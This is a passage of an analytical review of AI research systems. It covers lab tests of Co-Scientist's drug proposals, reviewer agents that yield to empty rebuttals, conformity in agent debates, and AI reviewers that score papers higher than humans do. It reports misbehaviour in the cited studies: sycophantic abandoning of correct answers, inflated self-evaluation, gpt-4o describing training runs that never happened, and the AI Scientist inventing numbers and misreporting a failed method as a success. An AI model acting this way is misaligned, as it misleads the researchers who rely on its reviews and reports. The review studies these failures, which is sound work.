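For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts who had set them also rated hypotheses from Co-Scientist, o1 and the two Gemini models, without knowing which system had written each one. Co-Scientist got the highest average scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09), and the best average preference rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4.

If the experts had ordered the four systems at random, each would be expected to have an average rank of 2.5, with a standard error of about 0.34 over 11 goals. Co-Scientist's average was 0.14 better than that, and if there were no ties, the other three must have averaged about 2.55. The result is therefore compatible with a real preference for Co-Scientist and also with none. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation was small and subjective. They also say the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo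 ratings, but 11 rankings are too few to establish that.

In a larger evaluation, nine blood and cancer specialists from one institution, split into two groups, assessed 78 of Co-Scientist's proposals for using existing drugs against cancer. They mostly agreed or strongly agreed with statements about the proposals' significance and rigour, and the two groups' ratings were strongly correlated (0.745). However, another specialist had already removed proposals that looked clinically implausible, so the ratings cover only those that passed this screening. The evaluation also included no proposals from people or other models for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how generous the specialists were.

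### Laboratory tests

Before the laboratory work, the Reflection agent scored 40,696 pairs of drugs and cancers from 1 to 5. Gottweis and colleagues compared the scores with the Cancer Dependency Map, a public database that uses experiments disabling genes in cancer cells to estimate how likely a cell is to need a given gene to survive. The 202 pairs with the top score involved genes that the cells were more likely to need than those in any lower-scoring group. This is some of the better evidence for the reviewer, since the comparison uses experimental data. But the model could have learned some of the same facts in training, and the researchers did not exclude genes that nearly all cells need.

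For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, specialists received 30 top-ranked drug candidates and chose five to test, three of which inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells. The first list could include drugs with earlier laboratory evidence against the disease, so the researchers then asked for candidates without such evidence. Specialists picked three from the new list, and one, KIRA6, clearly worked in some of the cell lines tested.

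Laboratory tests can add to a model's review, as the drug KIRA6 shows. Co-Scientist predicted in its proposal that KIRA6 would be especially effective against leukaemia cells with the FLT3-ITD mutation, and singled out MOLM-13, a cell line with that mutation. The Reflection agent gave the proposal 4 out of 5 for correctness and 3 for novelty. It judged the predicted selectivity plausible but untested, noted that the drug lacked human safety data, and asked for tests on more cell lines.

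The experiments measured the concentration needed to cut cell viability by half, so a lower number means a more sensitive cell.

| Cell line | Concentration of KIRA6 (nM) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 |
| TK6 (non-leukaemia control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (AML, the line named in the proposal) | 1,750 |

KIRA6 worked best on KG-1a, at about one-eighteenth of the concentration that the control cells needed. MOLM-13, the least sensitive line, needed almost ten times as much as the control cells. The candidate was worth testing, but the prediction about where it would work was wrong. The reviewer's request for more cell lines was good advice, but it took an experiment to reveal the error. Gottweis and colleagues present KIRA6 as a success because of the result in KG-1a, and suggest that it may suit leukaemias that resemble stem cells. They arrived at that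 explanation after seeing the data, so it needs its own test.

Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, five had a stronger joint effect than expected, one did not, and one gave a mixed result. In KG-1a cells, three had a stronger joint effect than expected, two did not, and two gave mixed results. For liver fibrosis, experts chose three top-ranked biological targets, and drugs against two of them reduced fibrosis in lab-grown liver tissue without harming the cells. The researchers describe these tests as preliminary because all of them used cells or tissue in the laboratory, and many drugs that work there fail in patients.

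The remaining test concerned how a family of mobile genetic elements spreads between species of bacteria. A research group had found the answer experimentally but had not yet published it. Given minimal background, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first in its tournament: the elements interact with the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria. The match did not depend on an expert choosing from a list, but the test covered only one question, which the group chose knowing that it had an interesting answer.

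None of these experiments tested hypotheses that the tournament had ranked low. Even if three of five top-ranked drugs work, the ranking has helped only if a smaller share of the low-ranked drugs would have worked. Experts also chose most of the candidates from the top of the list, so their judgement accounts for some of the success. A direct test would run the same assays on a random sample of low-ranked candidates and hide the rankings from the people choosing and testing them.

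The laboratory results also came after the tournament, so they could not correct its ratings. If a poor hypothesis wins in Co-Scientist, it may be hard to tell whether the error came from the Generation agent's sources, the Reflection agent's review or the debate. Ding and colleagues cite benchmarks in which even leading models found the faulty step in a multi-agent run only about 14% of the time.

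## How reviewer agents respond when authors push back

A reviewer's score can also change when the paper stays the same. At many conferences, authors answer reviews in a written rebuttal, and reviewers may then revise their scores. Some automated systems copy this stage, including ScientistTwo and the simulated conference in *LLM-REVal*.

A reviewer agent is justified in raising its score after a rebuttal that points out a table it overlooked or supplies an ablation it asked for. If the rebuttal only insists that the reviewer is wrong, raising the score is capitulation, because the reviewer drops a valid criticism without new evidence. The two cases look the same in a system that records only final scores.

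### Measuring whether a reviewer discriminates

A reviewer that discriminates raises its score more often after valid rebuttals than after empty ones. The difference between the two chances measures this:

$$D = P(\text{score rises} \mid \text{valid rebuttal}) - P(\text{score rises} \mid \text{empty rebuttal}).$$

Suppose two reviewers each receive 20 valid rebuttals and 20 empty ones.

| Reviewer | Rises after valid rebuttals | Rises after empty rebuttals | $D$ |
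|---|---|---|---|
| A, which discriminates | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
| B, which yields to both | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |

Reviewer B accepts slightly more of the valid rebuttals, so a test without empty rebuttals would favour it. But a rise in B's score is almost no evidence that a rebuttal was valid. If half of all rebuttals are valid, about 89% of those that raise A's score are valid, compared with about 51% for B. If one rebuttal in five is valid, the figures fall to 67% and 21%. With 20 rebuttals of each kind, $D$ has a standard error of about 0.11, which is small enough to separate A from B but not two reviewers a few points apart.

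Some scores would rise even if the program just asked for the score again. Both terms include these rises, so the subtraction removes them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) uses a similar control for debates among agents, comparing agents that reconsider an answer alone with agents that see other agents' positions or reasoning.

Counting changes of mind without checking whether they were justified can be badly misleading. *FIGS* (2026) describes 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence partway through. An existing metric that counts reversals recorded a reversal in 25 of them. The *FIGS* judge, which assesses whether a change was warranted, judged 14 of those 25 reversals to be justified.

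### Models that abandon correct answers

Research on capitulation began with studies of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. *Not One Belief* (2026) credits Perez and colleagues with documenting the tendency and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues with finding it across commercial assistants. Other early work found that ChatGPT often could not defend a correct answer against invalid arguments. *Not One Belief* adds that challenges with no content lead models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones.

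Most of the experiments use questions with known answers instead of reviews. A correct first answer represents a valid criticism, which the model should keep, and a wrong first answer represents a mistaken criticism, which it should drop.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, answer 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five datasets. They then challenged each model with a conflicting answer from another model. In each case, exactly one of the two answers was correct. Their "correction rate" is the share of correct challenges accepted minus the share of incorrect ones accepted, which is $D$ in percentage points.

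| How the challenge reached the model | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, in a new session | 55.7% | 31.1% | 24.6 |
| "Are you sure?" plus the other answer | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22.0 |
| The other model's full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21.1 |
| A short remark on where the reasoning diverged | 58.8% | 38.1% | 20.8 |
| Half of the other model's reasoning | 51.9% | 34.3% | 17.6 |
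| A flat assertion that the answer should be the other one | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17.1 |
| The other answer alone, in a formal prompt | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15.2 |

Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding. The flat assertion gave no reasons and was by far the most persuasive challenge, but its difference was among the lowest because it changed right and wrong answers almost equally. The formal prompt had the lowest difference because the models rejected most of its challenges, including the right ones.

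The models did respond to the quality of an argument. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade both sides in 319 of the disagreements with full reasoning, using a 25-point scale. When a model changed its answer, the challenge scored 0.89 points higher on average than the original answer. When it kept its answer, the original scored 2.58 points higher.

To test for unsupported yielding, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, told a model that had answered correctly that the user thought the answer was something else, and asked whether it was sure. To test for rational updating, they gave a model that had answered wrongly a reference note with supporting evidence. Unsupported yielding and rational updating were both common in four small open-weight models.

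| Model | Gave up a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer given evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | −9.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | −9.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | +36.6 |

The two Llama models changed their answers more readily under pressure than in response to evidence. The comparison is a little unfair to all four models, because the questions a model got wrong are presumably harder for it than those it got right. Presenting the same reference note as the user's own opinion lowered every model's correction rate, by 7 to 15 points. A reviewer that behaved this way would discount good evidence because it came from the author, yet still give way when the author merely disagreed.

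These models are older or smaller than the ones that run current research systems, so their rates may not carry over, particularly since rates differ so much from model to model. In *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), a coherent argument for a wrong option made GPT-5.1 abandon 23.4% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B abandon 97.3%. The length of the argument mattered much less than the model. Nikeghbal and colleagues also turned off extended reasoning, which a reviewer agent would normally use.

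### AI referees compared with human reviewers

*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 when they refereed 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a quarter of which had been rejected. After confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence, scores rose for 81% of the papers (89% according to a figure caption) and fell for none. The mean score rose by 0.53 points on a 10-point scale (0.42 with Gemini and 0.65 with GPT-5.1).

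Random rescoring would have lowered some scores, so noise is not a good explanation for the gains. But the experiment measures only the second term of $D$, because no paper received a valid rebuttal for comparison. If valid rebuttals had raised the scores of 95% of papers, $D$ would be 0.14. The gains were about as large for rejected papers as for the most distinguished ones, so the rebuttals would change a ranking of the papers less than they would change which papers reach a pass mark.

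Human reviewers also change their scores after rebuttal. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, compared scores before and after the rebuttal period for about 73,000 reviews. In 2024, 81% of scores stayed the same, 17% rose and 1% fell. In 2025, 75% stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell. The average score rose by 0.28 points in 2024 and 0.37 in 2025. Both increases were smaller than the AI referees' average, even though some of the human reviewers had seen new results.

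Those rates make human reviewers look firmer than they are, because many never replied to the authors. In the same data, about 35% of the reviewers who took part in the discussion raised their scores in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and fewer than 2% lowered them. These figures are a fairer comparison with an AI referee, which always responds, and the share who raised their scores is about half of the 81%. Typical human increases were also larger, about 1.7 points, partly because ICLR's scale at the time skipped some values.

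Kargaran and colleagues used a language model to sort the rebuttals by strategy, and found that rebuttals that clarified a point with evidence were more likely to raise a score than vague or generic defences. Human reviewers therefore appear to distinguish valid rebuttals from empty ones to some extent, but nobody has labelled the ICLR rebuttals as valid or empty, so $D$ for people remains unknown.

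Lu (2026) reports in *From peer review nuances to best practices* that at another conference, EMNLP 2025, the overall score changed after the rebuttal in 29.7% of 3,006 reviews. Most of the changes were half a point, and about two-thirds of those were at a boundary where they could alter the recommendation. Lu does not separate rises from falls, so the 29.7% does not measure how often authors persuaded human reviewers to raise their scores.

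### Why models yield

The usual explanation is training on human approval. After learning to predict text and then follow instructions, most chat models go through preference training, which rewards the kinds of answers people rated highly. People often rate agreement highly, so the model learns to agree.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. In one of its three tests, which resembles an author's rebuttal, the model answers a question in mathematics or medicine and GPT-5.5 then writes increasingly forceful objections. The score is how often the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

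| Model | After text prediction | After instruction training | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

All three models gave way most often before anyone had trained them to please people, and preference training raised the rate in only one. The first column is the least reliable, because models at that stage often produce incoherent text, which the researchers filtered out. Scores on the other two tests, which measured agreeing with opinions and flattering the user, instead rose sharply during instruction training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Human approval may still contribute indirectly, if developers choose instruction data that people like, but it can't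 fully explain why models yield to a rebuttal.

A second explanation is that a model gives too much weight to the latest message. Models have to revise their answers when a user adds information, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deference to false claims is the same process with too much weight on the user's assertion. They found that the internal components behind deference also matter for updating in general. Ma and colleagues found substantial overlap between the components that drive yielding and those that drive justified updates.

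Kim and Khashabi's results fit this account. The models accepted a competing answer, presented with its full reasoning, 56.1% of the time when it came as a follow-up, compared with 43.6% when both answers arrived together. But the follow-up also came from a user who disagreed, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of the source.

Tone also affects whether models accept an answer. They accepted it 84.5% of the time from the flat assertion and 24.1% of the time from the formal answer-only prompt, though neither gave any reasons. Part of that gap may come from an instruction in the formal prompt to take the model's own earlier analysis into account.

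### When several reviewers share a discussion

Conformity among reviewers is a related problem in systems where several agents discuss a paper. Unlike the author, fellow reviewers usually have no stake in the result, and their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached it separately. Human reviewers also conform to one another. Kargaran and colleagues found that disagreement among a paper's reviewers fell by 9% to 10% over the rebuttal period, and that the other reviewers' scores were among the best predictors of a change in a reviewer's score. Many score changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, which left authors very little time to respond.

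In a debate, several copies of a language model, or several different models, answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Du and colleagues reported early on that this improves accuracy. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites later work by Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference between debate and independent answering once both used the same method to combine the answers.

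How a debate affects an agent depends largely on whether other agents agree with it. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, but a wrong majority suppressed the agents' own corrections. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that an agent is most likely to drop a correct answer when no other agent agrees with it, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models and datasets. This is a problem for peer review, where only one reviewer may notice a serious flaw.

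*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that repeating one assertion can sway a model about as much as a real majority can. Five reviews from the same base model could sway a sixth reviewer in this way, since they may repeat a single mistake in slightly different words.

A research system can't detect that a reviewer has capitulated to pushback by asking how sure it is of its new score. In the same experiments, models gave their original correct answers a probability of 0.90 on average, and the wrong answers they switched to a probability of 0.92. Confidence in the first answer barely predicted which answers would change.

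A model that gives in may still retain its original view internally. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), an agent first completes a statement alone, then sees unanimous peers who disagree. In all four models tested, the internal states of agents that gave in still represented the premise behind their first answer. Artificially restoring that premise brought back the original answer in two Qwen models but not in Gemma. Apparent consensus may therefore be partly a change only in what the agents write.

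*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) includes a small pilot in which adding two more reviewers did not improve the first one's results. Three agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, worked in turn on three of the 30 artifacts from the fresh-session experiment. The worker reviewed each artifact and listed its findings. The verifier saw each finding with the worker's reasoning and confirmed or rejected it, and the director made the final decision on the confirmed findings. The worker reported 15 findings, and the verifier and director accepted all of them, so F1 stayed at 0.329.

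Many of those findings should probably have failed. Three artifacts contain 15 planted errors, so with 15 findings, an F1 of 0.329 means only about five matched a planted error. Some of the other ten may have been real defects that nobody planted, but probably not all of them were.

Song attributes the result to the verifier seeing the worker's conclusions, because it produced confident justifications for every finding, even borderline ones. But the pilot had no condition in which the verifier judged the artifact before seeing the worker's view, so the same model may simply have found the same claims convincing twice. With only 15 cases, a verifier that rejects one finding in ten would still confirm all of them about a fifth of the time. The pilot gives reason for caution about one design, and Song declines to rely on its conclusions in a later paper.

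### Whether a shared base model makes it worse

No one appears to have tested whether a reviewer gives in more easily to an author built on the same base model. Testing this would require showing valid and empty rebuttals from several author models to reviewers built on each of those models, then comparing $D$ for same-model and mixed pairs.

A reviewer may give in more readily when it runs on the same model as the author. A rebuttal that seems plausible to the model that wrote it will probably seem plausible to a copy of that model, as Ding and colleagues argued about debate, and its wording will be familiar too. But a reviewer can give in only on a flaw it has already noticed, and misconceptions it shares with the author mostly go uncriticized, so the two never argue about them.

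The nearest evidence comes from Nikeghbal and colleagues, who had seven models each write arguments for wrong answers. They then showed the arguments in a fresh session to the same model or to a different one that had answered correctly. In the cross-model comparison, which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in how often answers changed, and which model wrote the argument explained 12.0%. If these are shares of one total, about 11% is left for everything else, including any special effect of a shared model. By this evidence, whether a reviewer changes its answer depends much more on the reviewer's model than on the model that wrote the argument.

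Picking the most effective argument for each question from all the models' arguments raised the rate by up to 23.6 points over the challenged model's own arguments. The best of several attempts will usually beat a single one, so this increase doesn't mean other models argue better.

Labeling the argument's source had a clearer effect. When the models were told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session, the share of correct answers they abandoned rose by an average of 7.1 percentage points. It rose for every model, including GPT-5.1 (7.0 points) and Qwen3.5-4B (18.7 points). A same-model system that tells the reviewer who wrote the rebuttal could therefore weaken the review for no benefit.

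### Critics that never stop objecting

A reviewer that almost never changes its mind also has a $D$ of about zero. For example, it might raise its score after 1 of 20 valid rebuttals and 1 of 20 empty ones. Such a reviewer resists pressure, but the author can rarely correct its mistakes. In a system like ARIS, which requires the author to resolve every critical complaint, one mistaken objection could use up all the remaining rounds or push the author into retracting a sound claim.

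Some models resist correction on questions where they need it. Ma and colleagues' tests included TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The four models corrected only 7% to 17% of their wrong answers when given a reference note, but gave up 23% to 52% of their correct answers under pressure alone. The notes came from retrieved Wikipedia pages and may not always have settled the question. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer could abandon valid criticisms too easily while holding on to its own misconceptions.

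*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* found a milder version of this among agents in the minority. They kept a correct position more readily than they corrected a wrong one, which suggests a bias towards their first answer. A reviewer can also keep objecting by raising new complaints, as in Song's repeated reviews.

### Remedies that researchers have measured

Training a reviewer not to yield can make it stubborn. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their four models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B then yielded 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its wrong answers 53.7 points less often when it saw evidence. Its $D$ therefore got worse by about 21 points. The same training made Qwen3-8B, which had rarely yielded before, yield more often on all four datasets.

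Training on both goals together did better. Llama-3.1-8B improved on both in three of the four datasets, and Qwen3-8B in only one. In one of Llama's three, yielding fell by 46.9 points and correction rose by 13.5. Ma and colleagues also tried adjusting the models' internal states directly to reduce yielding without affecting updates, and report modest gains that varied by model.

Most developers of research systems can't retrain the base model, but they can change what the reviewer sees. Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting the two positions side by side in a new session, which had the highest average difference in their experiment. It beat a full-reasoning follow-up by 3.5 points, but nearly all of that gain came from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama 4 Scout, whose differences rose by 15 and 13 points. The average change for the other six models was close to zero. Most of those six accepted fewer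 challenges in the new session, but they rejected correct ones about as often as incorrect ones.

Some evidence also supports having the reviewer commit to a judgement before the discussion. In *Silent Dissent*, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to unanimous peers 8% of the time when it could see its own earlier answer and 89% of the time when the researchers hid it. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that a program should store the reviewer's first score and reasons and include them in the prompt when the rebuttal arrives. Seeing its first answer might also make a reviewer stick to a mistaken criticism, so developers should test this remedy with valid rebuttals as well as empty ones.

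A rule that a score may rise only for new evidence seems sensible, but no one has measured its effect on reviewer agents. Asking authors for reasons would not be enough, because Kim and Khashabi's models accepted wrong answers 45.2% of the time when the answers came with full reasoning, and 16.4% when they came alone in the formal prompt. The evidence would have to be something a program can check, such as a result file that did not exist at the first review. The rule would also need to let the reviewer reopen a criticism when the rebuttal cites a specific passage in the original paper, or it would shut out authors who correctly point to a table the reviewer missed.

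## Internal scores compared with human judgement of finished papers

A reviewer agent that resists every empty rebuttal may still have scored the paper too high at first. Researchers have checked this directly by having people score the same papers. The internal scores were higher than the human scores, by more than two points out of ten in an early system and by one or two grades out of six in a recent one.

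### Agent Laboratory's papers

Schmidgall and colleagues made the clearest early measurement in January 2025. Their system, Agent Laboratory, wrote 15 papers without human help, answering five research questions with each of three models. Ten volunteer PhD students then reviewed three papers each, using NeurIPS conference criteria.

The internal reviewer, whose design came from the 2024 AI Scientist, scored the papers on the same criteria. Schmidgall and colleagues describe its scores as self-evaluation and attribute an example review to o1-mini, one of the three models that wrote the papers, so the reviewer probably ran on whichever model had written the paper it was scoring.

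| Author model | Internal score (out of 10) | Human score (out of 10) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| o1-mini | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| o1-preview | 5.9 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Average, as published | 6.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

Accepted papers at NeurIPS 2024 had an average score of about 5.85. The internal reviewer scored the typical Agent Laboratory paper slightly above that average, while student reviewers scored it two points below. The gap was widest on clarity, which the internal reviewer rated 3.6 out of 4 and the students rated 2.4.

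The two columns also rank the models in opposite orders, though with about ten human reviews per model, that could be chance. A developer choosing by internal score would have picked gpt-4o, which also came last when the students rated experiments, writing and usefulness separately.

The example review gave its paper a 7 and recommended acceptance. It criticized the study for using only one dataset, trying few remedies and saying little about social impact. None of these objections depends on whether the results are right. In a different paper, gpt-4o described tuning and training runs that never happened.

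The 2.3-point gap could have several causes. The system used the same reviewer's scores while it edited each paper, so selection probably raised them, and the reviewer may be lenient towards all papers. No other model scored the 15 papers, so the share of the gap due to self-preference or shared errors is unknown. Unlike the reviewer, researchers who steered the system did not overrate their own papers. They gave them an average of 4.13, and outside researchers gave them 4.38.

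### The AI Scientist's reviewer on conference papers

The original version of Agent Laboratory's internal reviewer had matched human accuracy on ICLR submissions. The newer o4-mini reviewer in the AI Scientist has a similar record. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's, and tested papers from 2025 separately because the model could not have seen those decisions in training. They took the human baseline from a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions.

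The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Both the model and the human committees score 0.66, but they make opposite mistakes. The model accepts 83% of the good papers and 52% of the bad ones, while the committees accept 48% and 17%.

This matters a lot when most of the papers are bad. Suppose an automated system writes 100 papers, 10 of which deserve acceptance, and that the conferences' decisions are correct.

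| | o4-mini reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving papers accepted | 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 | 10 × 0.48 = 4.8 |
| Undeserving papers accepted | 90 × 0.52 = 46.8 | 90 × 0.17 = 15.3 |
| All papers accepted | 55.1 | 20.1 |
| Share of accepted papers that deserve it | 15% | 24% |

If 10% of all papers deserve acceptance, 15% of the papers the model approves deserve it, so its approval adds little information. The reported margin of error on the model's false accept rate is 10 percentage points, which puts the 15% between 13% and 18%. If only 1% of all papers deserved acceptance, the share among approved papers would be under 2%.

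The model's rejections are more informative than its acceptances. It rejects about 45 of the 100 papers, and only 1.7 of those (4%) should have been accepted. Human reviewers reject 80, of which 5.2 (6.5%) should have been accepted. A developer could reasonably use such a reviewer to discard weak drafts, but its approval is a poor reason to publish one.

Lu and colleagues also report that the model had a higher F1 than the human committees, 0.67 to 0.49. F1 depends heavily on the share of papers in the test that were accepted. In the 2025 set, 44% had been accepted, so a reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 2 × 0.44 / 1.44 ≈ 0.61. The NeurIPS papers had a lower acceptance rate, which lowers the human F1. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the two conferences is not exact.

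### Three papers at a workshop

Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the AI Scientist's papers, with the organisers' consent, to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative and unexpected results in deep learning. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones.

One of the three manuscripts, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33. That was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, which the other two did not reach. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the paper, but the team withdrew it, as they had planned to do with all three.

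The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If each of the three manuscripts had a 70% chance, at most one would be accepted about 22% of the time, so the result is consistent with the manuscripts being as good as ordinary workshop papers or somewhat weaker. The team's own researchers judged that one of the three met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

People had chosen the three manuscripts by filtering for the most promising output at every stage. At the end, they checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code implemented the idea and ran without errors, and that the formatting was correct. Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same papers along with others. That is a fair defence of the claim that the system can write such a paper, but the people filtering were also doing the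 reviewer's job of finding the good papers among the bad. They could also compare the code with the idea, which a reviewer that reads only the PDF cannot do.

### A quality trend measured by the internal reviewer

The *Nature* paper's forecast of progress depends on the internal score. Lu and colleagues had the AI Scientist write papers with models released over about two years, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and the o4-mini reviewer gave higher scores to papers written with newer models. Scores also rose when each paper got more computing time. Lu and colleagues say the trend across models "strongly implies" that future versions will be substantially more capable. A summary on the website of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI centre, calls it "a scaling law for scientific quality".

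A reviewer that scored every paper two points too high would not change the slope of the trend, but one whose generosity varied with the author model could distort it. Newer models may write more fluently and add more of the ablations and qualifications that AI reviewers reward, in which case part of the rise reflects better presentation of equally weak research. Reviewer error can also hide improvement. In Agent Laboratory, internal scores fell slightly from gpt-4o to o1-preview while human scores rose, narrowing the gap between them from 2.7 points to 1.9.

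The system did not choose papers by this score, so selection is not a concern here. Better models probably do write better papers, but how much better is unclear, because the release-date chart shows only how o4-mini's scores changed. Each point on the chart averages three or six papers, so people could score a blind sample from across the range without much work.

### Three model reviewers at one conference

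Bianchi, Queen and colleagues organised Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required an AI system as the main author of every paper and used models as reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes how they had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each score 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6 with the same prompt. They had tuned the prompt on past ICLR papers so that the models' scores tracked human ones. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the models' reviews.

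| Reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

A paper that Gemini rated as average would have passed the 4.0 mark if Gemini had been the only reviewer, but failed by a wide margin if GPT-5 had been. Across pairs of models, scores had an average correlation of 0.48, so the models agreed moderately on which papers were better but disagreed on how good they were.

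Gemini's scores differed from the human expert's by an average of 2.73 points, more than half the length of the scale. Its scores cannot exceed 6, so if it scored nearly every paper above the human expert, as its average suggests, the experts' average was at most about 6 − 2.73 ≈ 3.3. The three models had given each of these papers an average of at least 4.0. The gap probably comes from both Gemini's leniency and the organisers' selection of papers with high scores.

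GPT-5's closeness to the experts needs the same caution. Selecting papers by the panel's average favours papers that each model happened to overrate, and a severe reviewer can overrate a paper somewhat without exceeding the human score. The distances in the table also don't show how well Gemini would do if a developer subtracted a constant from its scores. Since people read only the top 79 papers, nobody knows how many good ones the models rejected.

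The reviews were of mixed quality. Models caught a paper that gave different values for the same statistic in its text and its table, and all three noticed a paper whose abstract contradicted its results. Gemini called another paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that it reported only the favourable datasets.

GPT models helped write 62.5% of the accepted papers, and Claude and Gemini each helped write a third. Bianchi and colleagues don't break the scores down by which model helped write the paper, so their analysis doesn't test for self-preference, though the data needed to do so are public.

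### Original authors as graders

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, and had an author of each original paper grade the result. They wanted graders who knew the question thoroughly, whereas conference reviewers usually spend a few hours on a paper outside their own specialism. They also distrust blind review because a developer can submit many generated papers and announce only the acceptances.

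Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented graphics processors. One question asked how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled, and the other asked for a way to detect shifts in the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The human graders still gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 ("Strong Reject"), and both were confident.

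Each agent could also call a reviewer, which was a fresh session of the same model that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It mostly returned "Weak Reject", which agreed with the human verdicts that the papers should be rejected but was milder. Agent Laboratory's reviewer, by contrast, gave similarly weak papers scores that suggested NeurIPS might accept them. The two studies differ in model, prompt and reasoning effort, so it is unclear which of these made the later reviewer stricter.

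The reviewer also found many of the faults that the human graders considered most serious.

| Paper | Human grader | Same-model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits "appear hand-picked" | "hand-picked" traits, the "friendliest possible case" |
| Personas | "dense and heavily hedged" writing | a "40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" |
| TabPFN | Concluding that no signal works after a few fail is "a huge leap" | Failure of six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage" |

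The reviewer listed these faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They answered serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither went back to try a different approach. One agent declared its paper complete soon after another rejection, with about seven hours left. A stricter score might have helped. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a better-calibrated review could have pushed the agents to change direction.

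The agents also consulted outside reviewing tools. One of these, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts that the other tools and the same-model reviewer rated far less favourably, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. This outside tool was the least accurate of the reviewers. It also appears to have supplied the outside scores in the AppliedScientist revision experiment, so those scores are weaker evidence for the gains reported there.

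Both papers were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. When they repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the reviewer again rejected the drafts, which seem to have deserved it. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answer to the same question, which could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They have released the reviews and most of the records so that other experts can judge. This is a good response to the concern about bias, but the sample is still only two papers.

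### Outside tests of other systems

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested the first AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, on research into making recommendation software use less energy. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. In one that ran, a method meant to save energy used more of it, but the system reported that the method improved accuracy. Several manuscripts contained invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder text "Conclusions Here".

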